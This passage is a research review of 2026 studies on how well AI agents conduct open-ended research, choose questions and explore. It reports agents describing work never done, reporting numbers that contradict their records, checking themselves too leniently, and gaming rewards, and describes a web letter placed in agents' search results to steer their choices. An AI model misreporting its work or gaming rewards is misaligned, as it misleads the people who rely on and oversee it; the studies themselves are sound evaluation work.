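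Hazra's case is probably the clearest success, because the question was new to her and the answer held up in a separate check. But Ai2 chose which cases to report, and none of them includes a count of the surprises that led nowhere.

Checking also accounts for most of the expense. In the cancer study, each hypothesis cost about 20 cents to generate and test, and a specialist needed about ten minutes to review it. A run of 500 costs around $100 in computing, but reviewing only the 108 positive results at that pace would take 18 hours. The students also found that they had to use more judgment when working with the system.

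## Choosing research questions and abandoning dead ends

AutoDiscovery can test hundreds of bad hypotheses because each costs about 20 cents. A research project that lasts several days has room for only a few serious attempts, so the researcher has to judge early which ideas deserve a proper test, and later whether the whole approach has failed. Most automatic tests of research agents avoid this problem by supplying a score. An agent can then do well by hill-climbing (repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise the score).

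Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on research that has no such score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and had the paper's authors grade the agent's work. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works alongside the original study without seeing it. The agent can't look up or remember the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

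### Six days on two unpublished questions

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Neither research question included hints about promising approaches.

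Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 for model usage, separate credit for computing, and web access. It could start subagents (other copies of the model that handle part of the work) and get reviews of its drafts from a subagent and three outside AI tools.

The authors gave the personality paper a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("Strong Reject") on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing rented machines, and their literature reviews impressed both graders. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas. Their problems began when they had to decide which of these ideas to keep.

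Kirgis and colleagues barred agents from writing the paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, because agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too soon. The personality agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results and ended its exploration after five hours. The detector agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, and never changed its approach again even though it had more than 100 hours left.

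The agents rejected ideas after small tests, often on hand-picked or synthetic data, and treated negative results from these weak tests as if they came from strong ones. If an agent gives a hypothesis a 50% probability, and its test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time with a 5% false positive rate, a negative result should lower that probability only to 42%. With the same false positive rate, a test that detects real effects 90% of the time should lower it to about 10%.

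The order of the tests made this worse. The agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis and moved to safer ones as each failed. If a test misses a real effect 70% of the time, an agent working in this order will usually discard its most ambitious hypothesis even if it is right. The detector agent eventually argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this conclusion "a huge leap".

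### Criticism answered with caveats

The reviewing subagent saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. For example, it pointed out that the personality agent had picked traits that were easy to tell apart. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, noticed that the agent replaced each hypothesis it dropped with a narrower and duller one.

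The agents noticed some anomalies and acted on them. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse the detector agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The personality agent compared its method fairly with a rival, and the result overturned its main claim. The agents changed particular claims and experiments in response to these discoveries, but never the project as a whole. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in either run.

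Neither agent started again, although either could have handed the question to a new subagent with no record of the failed attempts. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent has 100 hours left, and polishing its current paper has a 5% chance of making it acceptable. If a fresh start takes 50 hours and has a 15% chance of producing an acceptable paper, at least one of two fresh starts has a 28% chance of succeeding. The agents had plenty of resources to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

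The agents thus gave up on individual ideas too soon and stuck with a failing project too long. An instruction to persevere might fix the first problem but make the second worse. In both cases the agents misjudged how much weight to give a disappointing result and what it was evidence against.

To check whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It found a real dataset, whereas Opus had used mostly synthetic ones, but it again ran tests that were too small and made no new contribution. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of Nature's news story, reports that at least one expert still thinks a more restrictive scaffold would solve part of the problem.

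Two papers are a very small sample, so the scores are weak evidence of how often agents fail. An agent that could produce an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The logs are better evidence of how these agents failed, since similar faults appeared in the pilot runs and the rerun. The experiment also required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing, which may have contributed to the detector agent's negative result.

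The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The AI reviewers had no such stake and also rejected the drafts, but they might reject every paper. As simple controls, the AI reviewers could review the human papers too, and other experts could grade the human and AI papers without knowing which were which.

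### Follow-up projects from national laboratories

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a larger test. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, supplied unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One scientist, for example, wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate, and the agent had to decide which experiments would show this. Nine agents attempted every project, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

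None of the 135 papers met every condition. In 114 of them, the agent described work it had never done, reported numbers that contradicted its records, or wrote code that did not match the paper.

| Agent | Papers free of such problems, out of 15 | Share of the project's own conditions met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% |
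| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 44% |

The table shows the agents doing better than the headline figure of zero suggests. An agent that meets each of 40 independent conditions 95% of the time will meet all 40 only 13% of the time. Some conditions concerned paperwork, such as a dated plan, and 128 papers had inadequate required files or records. But 83 papers missed the scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra, the leading agent, also served as the judge, so it graded its own work.

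Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see what went wrong. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, then documented the shortfall or went ahead with a weaker solution when it could have kept trying. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, worked substantially on improving a method, acknowledged that the method did worse than the existing one on all three new materials, and wrote the paper around that result. It reported the failure honestly, but it never went back to look for a different method, even though it had no deadline.

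In 58 of the 64 runs, agents checked their own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments in two configurations but scheduled them in only one. It then built a checker from that schedule, and the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. The checker could not have caught the missing experiments because the schedule omitted them.

The audit may not apply to the best agents. The paper says the 64 audited runs cover all nine agents, but it draws them from 105 submissions, the number seven agents would produce. Its description of the models omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the researchers may have added them after the audit. These two agents, the newest of the nine, did much better than most of the others on honesty and completeness, but still did not satisfy the scientists.

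### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

In both of these tests, people supplied the question. To choose its own, an agent needs research judgment, the ability to tell which questions, proposals and results deserve more work. Bao, Wu and colleagues surveyed 6,749 scientists to study this judgment in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026). They extracted the central puzzle from each scientist's recent preprint, had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it, and asked the scientist to rate five of those hypotheses.

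A null hypothesis predicts that an expected effect is absent, for example that a water filter makes no difference to the lead in people's homes. Only 0.8% of the human papers proposed one as their main hypothesis, and every model did so much less often. In 91% of the cases where the scientists had proposed a null, no model did. This matters for noticing anomalies because an agent that rarely considers that an expected effect might be missing will seldom design a test to find out. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the scientists may have had preliminary results that pointed to a null, but the gap remained when models received the paper's introduction or could search the web.

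Models also judged ideas poorly. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the hypotheses as the scientists had, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. The models rated almost everything as fairly good. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses 4.36. This leniency contrasts with the shadow evaluations, where the reviewing subagent rejected every draft. The models in the survey were older and were judging bare ideas, which have fewer visible flaws than a finished paper, but an agent choosing a project also has only bare ideas to judge.

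Training helped. The researchers took Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, and trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The result is a reward model, which gives each hypothesis a score s. Under the standard formula for such training,

P(A rated above B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Training adjusts the scores to make this probability high when the scientist did prefer A. The researchers also required a wider gap between the scores when the scientist's ratings were further apart. They then tested how often the model picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher, where guessing would be right half the time:

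| | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research as judge | 43% | 41% | 55% |

Bao and colleagues point out that the trained models beat 61%, the rate at which independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better. The comparison is loose, because those reviewers judged whole papers by other people, whereas the scientists rated short hypotheses about their own work. The table shows that models can learn something about expert judgment from a modest amount of data, but not that the preferred ideas would have worked, since nobody carried them out. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-generated ideas lost most of their apparent novelty once people tried them.

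It also matters whose judgment the model learns. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citation-based feedback from the research community to train a model to judge and propose ideas. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate reward model on each researcher's own ratings. Citations reflect what many people found useful, but they favour subjects that are already popular. An individual's ratings may preserve that person's unusual interests, but also their unusual mistakes. In the survey, scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they weighted the probability that a hypothesis was true more than twice as heavily as its novelty. A model that learned these preferences would steer agents away from surprising ideas.

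*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares agents' research proposals with published papers instead of using ratings. The agents receive a field's literature up to the end of 2025, and their proposals are compared with the papers that people in the field published in 2026. Even with up to 17 times as many proposals, the agents remained well below the human level. They were better at finding the directions that people took than at turning them into the specific approaches people used. This fits the shadow evaluations, where the first hypotheses were reasonable but the later decisions were poor. The test is limited as a measure of judgment because it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody in the field had.

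### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

A study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for research preprints, let agents work for much longer, a total of twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms, reviewed each other's work and wrote 936 studies. People supplied the topics, budgets and computers but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments used small language models so that other agents could check the results by running code.

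The agents were quite good at catching their own errors. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 publicly corrected a claim before publication. They were worse at deciding what a result meant. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none, much as the detector agent had. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service, noticed the anomaly, and interpreted it as the "collapse" of a model's ability to improve itself.

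Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts than people did. The size of this gap depends heavily on the comparison. In a blind comparison of 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints, two Gemini models scored the human papers only 0.39 points higher on a ten-point scale for novelty, and the agents' papers about 2 points higher for rigour. The agents' lead in overall quality came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results.

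The researchers also compared 125 agent studies of continual learning (how a model can learn new things without losing old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. But the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour new methods, while the agent studies had not gone through any such selection. The fairest comparison would be with all human submissions, including rejected ones. Still, selection alone probably can't explain a gap of 70 percentage points. The gap may also have arisen because, as Maier describes, most agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves but didn't propose a solution.

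### Crowding

In controlled trials in the 936-agent study, agents that could see each other's scores gathered around an early leader and explored less. Even without seeing each other, copies of the same model will probably favour the same project, because they tend to judge projects alike.

Suppose ten projects are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Ten agents with identical judgment will all choose the project worth 10 and produce a single result between them. If each took a different project, their results would together be worth 55. This example exaggerates the loss from duplication, because repeating a project can expose a mistake. But copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which would make them a weak check on each other.

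*Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes experiments in which Averroes Labs let 120 agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped about as much as if each agent had picked at random from 60 equally likely projects, in which case they would cover about 52 different projects. When the agents used a weighted random draw, the equivalent pool was about 890 projects, of which they would cover about 112.

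The draw works as follows:

1. The agent divides its field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each.
2. It gives each option a weight according to how much promising work it contains.
3. A computer program picks an option at random, using these weights.
4. The agent divides that option into narrower ones and repeats the process until it reaches a single project.

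The agent still decides what is worth doing, and the random draw stops every copy from choosing the same favourite. Agents that listed their options and then picked the best did not make clearly more varied choices than agents with no help. Fantl acknowledges that the researchers could not measure how much was lost by sending agents to projects they considered second-best. The method also does not cover what to do once results arrive. Amayuelas and colleagues contrast this kind of random sampling with curiosity, but it is useful here because the agent does not know what the others are doing, which is the information it most needs.

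Fantl's group then tried to spread the method by publishing a letter to AI agents. They ran about 5,300 agents on six models, put a link to the letter in the agents' search results, and tested about 50 versions. Changing the title to match the question agents were searching for raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Versions that gave orders deterred agents, and some OpenAI agents replied that a web page had no authority over their task. OpenAI agents doing a literature review never opened the letter in 221 runs. The choice of research direction therefore depended a good deal on how the agent searched and how a stranger worded a title. Someone with bad intentions could use the same techniques to draw agents towards useless projects.

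Agents could also share information directly. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), teams of agents share their successes and failures so that they repeat less of each other's work. The crowding around early leaders suggests a risk, because agents can use shared scores to gather around the leading approaches as well as to avoid failed ones. The system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) guards against this by withholding the shared knowledge from each new agent for its first 20 time steps, although the agent can read notes left by its own predecessors.

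Evidence is mixed on whether AI agents' research ideas are less diverse than people's. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent scaffolds and five language models. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers in the same areas, stayed closer to the literature the agents started from, and were less like the research people went on to do. Bao and colleagues found such clustering only in models that answer without reasoning first. Hypotheses from reasoning models were about as diverse as those of human authors.

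The two studies may both be right. Bao and colleagues compared different models' hypotheses about a puzzle that people had chosen, whereas Tang and Yang looked at ideas across a whole research area. Different models can give varied answers to one question even if copies of each model keep choosing the same questions. Bao and colleagues add that research could narrow even if AI ideas are diverse, because scientists may select the most familiar ones.

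### Problems that people had already posed

Considerable evidence points the other way. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that one manuscript by The AI Scientist, which generates its own ideas, scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues note that it was one of three submitted. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report that their system's solutions consistently beat the best human ones and that its papers got higher ratings than papers accepted at top conferences. However, AI reviewers gave those ratings, which calls for caution given what Bao and colleagues found about AI judges. A human expert also supplied each challenge.

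The strongest achievements are in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes two. In August 2026, an Anthropic staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. The model proved that more than 66% of these zeros do, up from the previous record of about 42%. In September, about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. OpenAI then announced that the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems.

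People had posed these problems and, in many cases, spent decades establishing that they mattered. But in the Riemann run, the model directed much of its own work within the problem. It made every mathematical choice, generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. It also ended up with a more modest result than the one it had set out to prove.

This looks like the detector agent's retreat to a weaker claim, but mathematicians had long tracked the proven percentage, so it was clear that 66% was a major advance. A proof attempt also fails more clearly than an underpowered experiment, because rewording the conclusion can't fill in a missing step. These differences may explain why agents can abandon bad approaches in mathematics but are still bad at it in experimental work. If so, agents struggle less with changing course in general than with judging ambiguous results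 and deciding what would be worth finding.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experiment comes closer to letting agents choose the question. They gave groups of coding agents a scope, from a narrow topic to a whole field, and told them to make useful progress, but supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. The agents clearly found plenty of questions they could answer, but the researchers describe much of the output as incremental and estimate that a full review would take months, so it is too early to say how many of the questions were worth asking.

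A discovery in molecular biology looks more like the work of an agent that noticed something odd. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on September 23 that Claude agents had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in DNA data. CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, was also first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that researchers prompted about 950 agents to search a huge DNA database, and that nobody yet knows what the system does.

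Anthropic's scientists chose the general question. They set up a research group to search DNA data for undescribed protein families, and Anthropic says they then gave Claude "only high-level direction". The agents seem to have decided for themselves which patterns deserved attention, which is a real part of research judgment. But people had sent them to look for unfamiliar things, so they could find one without departing from their task. It is also unclear from the phrase "high-level direction" whether an unexpected result changed the course of the search. The agents' records could answer this if they show what the agents planned before they found the repeats and what they did afterwards.

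## Training and designing agents to investigate better

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept polishing failing papers although they had the time and money to start again. Their training may be part of the reason. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that such training typically rewards only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. The agent then learns to pursue an anomaly only if doing so tends to improve the answer. Developers can change what they reward, build a scaffold that makes the agent record and test its beliefs, or wait for generally better models.

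### When following up an oddity pays

Suppose every training task contains something odd, such as a missing value in a table, and the agent has a limited number of steps. In most tasks the oddity is harmless. The agent solves 80% of these if it ignores the oddity and 76% if it investigates, because investigating sometimes makes it run out of steps. In the other tasks, the oddity is a sign that the data are corrupt. The agent solves 10% of these if it ignores the oddity and 70% if it investigates.

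| Share of tasks in which the oddity matters | Expected reward for ignoring it | Expected reward for investigating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 6.25% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Investigating pays once this share exceeds

c / (c + g)

where c is the success the agent loses by investigating harmless oddities and g is what it gains when the oddity matters. Here that is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.60), or 6.25%. People who build training tasks usually try to remove errors from them, so the share in training may be close to zero even if it is much higher in real research.

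Adding tasks that the agent can solve only by following up an oddity would change the incentive. But the harmless oddities need to stay, or the agent will learn to investigate everything instead of learning which oddities matter.

Training can reward investigation only if the agent sometimes investigates. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If the model investigates in 1% of its attempts and makes eight attempts per task, about 92% of the groups contain no investigation to reinforce. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) cites evidence from reasoning tasks that reinforcement learning mainly refines abilities a model already has. Developers may therefore have to prompt the model to investigate, or show it examples, before rewards can have much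 effect.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a training run in which a model nearly stopped investigating. The model had to judge whether programs were correct and could use tools to check them, but it was rewarded only for the right verdict. Its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on other problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The researchers think it learned to favour whichever verdict was more common.

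### Rewards for exploring

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how training on tasks affects exploration. They put agents in three text-based worlds involving household chores, science experiments and crafting objects from hidden recipes. The agents had 100 steps and no task except to learn about the world. The score was the share of listed places, objects and possible actions that they discovered. Ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks lowered the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 28.5% to 18.8%.

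The researchers then mixed in practice at exploring, with one exploration attempt for every five task attempts, and used the same score as the reward. They tested each version with and without a chance to explore before it received its task:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
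| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The combined training added 3.3 points even when the agent went straight to its task. In the failed attempts that Ye and colleagues examined, agents with task training alone repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error. Agents with both kinds of training repeated actions 25% of the time and recovered from 20% of errors.

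That is encouraging, but the reward is for coverage, and someone has to list what to find. An agent with twenty sources on water filters would earn the most by opening all twenty, and would earn nothing extra for pausing at the survey because the survey contradicted the laboratory test.

Meta-reinforcement learning avoids the list by making exploration pay through later success. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let an agent attempt the same task up to three times. After each failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same position, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context. Training maximises

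total reward = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃

where R₁ is the reward from the first attempt, and so on. The number γ, usually 0.6 in their experiments, sets how much later attempts count.

Suppose an agent that plays to win succeeds on 40% of first attempts but, after a failure, on only 10% of second attempts because it repeats its mistakes. An agent that explores succeeds on 30% of first attempts and, after a failure, on 60% of second attempts. A reward for one attempt favours playing to win, by 0.40 to 0.30. If the reward also counts the second attempt, with a discount factor of γ = 0.6, playing to win is worth 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44, and exploring is worth 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.55.

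Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way and compared it with the best of four standard reinforcement-learning methods, using the same number of training attempts for both. The tasks were Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop.

| | Standard training, one attempt | Standard training, up to three | Meta-reinforcement learning, one attempt | Meta-reinforcement learning, up to three |
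|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

The standard agents gained little from extra attempts. The new agents did worse on the first attempt at two of the three tasks, as expected if they used it partly to explore, but much better by the third attempt. Prompting an untrained model to reflect on its failures hardly helped, so the training mattered. The learned behavior also carried over to two kinds of household chore not included in the training, where success rose from 58% to 81% and from 36% to 50%. Training took about twice as long because the attempts have to run one after another.

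This is probably the best evidence that training can teach a language model to investigate. But in these tasks, the agent receives a signal when it has failed and can start over. Agents in the tests of open-ended research got no such signal, and a large part of what they got wrong was not recognising that their projects had failed.

### Rewards for surprise and information

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, adapted the older idea of a curiosity bonus to language models that solve mathematics problems. The simpler of their two bonuses is the average surprisal of the model's own answer. For an answer of T tokens,

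B = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token, given the question and the earlier tokens)

total reward = r + ω × min( |r| / κ, α × B )

Here r is the ordinary reward, α scales the bonus, and ω is its weight, which decreases during training. The cap |r| / κ prevents the model from getting more reward for strangeness than for correctness. If κ is 4 and ω is 1, for example, the bonus cannot exceed a quarter of the ordinary reward.

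The bonus raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. When the researchers kept ω constant instead of reducing it, the average stayed at 48.2%. The gain from the bonus was small and came from one small model, and the bonus is unrelated to noticing anomalies in the world.

The bonus also had a side effect that may be more relevant. It kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, because confident mistakes earned a smaller bonus than hesitant ones. During ordinary training, that gap gradually disappeared. A model whose confidence doesn't track its accuracy will be bad at telling what should surprise it.

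Other researchers reward the agent for what a query tells it. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), the reward is essentially

log P(correct answer after the query) − log P(correct answer before the query)

A random number would not change this probability and so would add no reward, which avoids the noisy-television problem. But developers need the correct answer to calculate the reward, so they can use it only on training tasks that somebody has already solved. They hope the habit carries over to unsolved tasks.

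*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) trained a search agent with a related reward. On one set of questions that require several documents, the agent matched its best performance with half as many turns. Calculating the reward made training 1.9 times slower, but the finished agent doesn't need it.

### Training research judgment

Bao and colleagues' reward model, trained on scientists' ratings, showed that a small model can learn some research judgment. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used far more data, about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and date. The model read the titles and abstracts in each pair and predicted which paper had more citations. It scored a point only if it chose correctly with the papers in both orders. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly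 above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data. Small models trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics.

The researchers then used one of these judges to train a second model to propose ideas. Three strong language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. But the figure was 73% when the judge used in training was an ordinary model that had learned nothing about citations. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from learning what language models rate highly. Nobody has carried out the ideas, so we don't know whether training with either judge leads to better research.

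This kind of training can also go wrong at first. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to earn the reward while leaving its reasoning incomplete. The researchers had to train it on examples of complete reasoning before using reinforcement learning.

### When agents report too much or chase novelty

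A developer could simply reward an agent for each real anomaly it reports. If false reports cost nothing, the agent should then report everything. Suppose instead that a correct report earns 1 point and a false one loses λ points. If the agent thinks an observation has a probability p of being a real anomaly, reporting it pays when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which means p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.25, the agent should report any anomaly it thinks is at least 20% likely to be real, and with λ = 4 the threshold rises to 80%. The right value depends on how much harm a missed anomaly does compared with the time a person loses on a false one. A good value of λ works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

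A penalty for misses can push an agent the other way, toward false alarms. In another experiment in *Beyond the Verdict*, the judge of programs lost half a point whenever it approved a faulty one. On hard problems, the share of its approvals that were right rose only from 78% to 81%, while the share of correct programs that it rejected rose from 23% to 37%.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the same problem in written answers. A common reward counts how many desired points an answer covers, so the model can add poor material without penalty. The paper's remedy is to reward a score that combines coverage with the share of the answer that is correct and necessary. A similar score could train agents to report anomalies, if the training data included a realistic number of ordinary observations.

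The stricter approach is to require proof. In the full version of the training in *Beyond the Verdict*, a judge that rejected a program got most of the credit only if it also supplied a valid input that made the program fail. Training could likewise require a data-analysis agent to show the conflicting rows, or to rerun the experiment and get the odd result again. This would discourage vague warnings, but it would not settle which real discrepancies matter. Nineteenth-century astronomers could demonstrate the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit without knowing that it would overturn a theory.

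Rewards for novelty or uncertainty can also fail. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) discusses systems in which one model writes problems for another and gets the highest reward when the second gets them right about half the time. This reward alone can lead the first model to write many near-copies of one problem. A question about a coin toss would also get the highest reward, although nobody can learn to answer it. The paper proposes estimating how much a model could learn from each question. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found that AutoDiscovery kept collecting rewards for variations on old surprises.

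### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

A scaffold can make an agent deal with its evidence without any further training. The most fully described example is the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026). It gives the agent a permanent record and a set of tools for changing it, with these rules:

1. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction it can test, a probability that the hypothesis is true, and a reason for that probability.
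2. After a test, the agent attaches the result and states a new probability. For results of calculations and analyses, the probability can change only if the agent certifies that the test was sound.
3. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. If it can't test the hypothesis further, it shelves it and says why.
4. The agent can refine a hypothesis or merge it with others only after attaching evidence to it or reaching a verdict.

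The researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 three open questions about which crystal structures a particular simulation method favours, and why. In one family of compounds, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation involving electrons, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a refined version, to which it assigned 0.58, and lowered that to 0.18 after further tests. Because both explanations had failed, the agent looked at a different part of the crystal, where it found an exception that became part of its final rule.

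As described at the start of this report, an agent with an ordinary planning scaffold never recorded a change of belief. An agent using the protocol updated its belief 78% of the time after recording evidence. But the tool for attaching evidence also prompts the agent for the new probability. The protocol is meant to build in this step, so the result doesn't show that the agent reasons better. The comparison also covers only how the two agents worked, not which one reached more accurate conclusions.

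No hypothesis that the agent first rated above 0.7 was refuted. The researchers note that these hypotheses may have deserved their ratings, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. The agent also certifies its own evidence, so it could dismiss an anomaly by declaring the test unsound. The researchers suggest having an independent auditor check the evidence instead.

How much the protocol helps depends on the model. The researchers repeated one task with three models, three times each:

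| Model | Average number of hypotheses | Average generations of refined hypotheses | What happened to the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.7 | 4.7 | Settled or shelved all |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7 | 1.7 | Left 36% open |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 0.7 | Settled or shelved all in two runs, abandoned all in the third |

In its failed run, GPT-4.1 did calculations but never attached the results to a hypothesis, so the record could not help it use them.

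*EvoBelief* (2026) has the agent commit to a prediction from each rival hypothesis before running a test. This seems especially useful for noticing anomalies, because the agent can then compare the result with a definite expectation, which Sun and colleagues' robotics agents lacked. *Pro² Agent* (2026) has the agent list the problems that limit performance, with evidence for each, before it looks for solutions.

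### Separate critics

Another remedy is to have a second model look for problems. Shin's critic succeeded at this, though on cases where every omitted finding appeared in plain words.

Critics need the right training too. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) compared several ways of training a model to check answers sentence by sentence. The model became steadily better at detecting incorrect sentences only when it received an extra reward for finding them and a penalty for missing them. It became worse at detecting them with the two other combinations of rewards.

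A critic may work best if it doesn't share the main agent's expectations. Couch and Altman found that models could read surprising plots reliably if they couldn't see the conversation and were told to ignore the axis labels. Couch points out that the main agent can't work this way because it often needs the labels to make sense of the data. The main agent also has to take the critic seriously, which neither the models in Couch and Altman's tests nor the agents in the shadow evaluations reliably did. A scaffold could require the agent to enter each criticism in a record like the protocol's and then test it, which would at least make it visible when the agent dismissed one.

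### How much scaffolds matter

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* concludes that better scaffolds alone can't repair agents' reasoning, partly because scaffold choice accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success in its tests.

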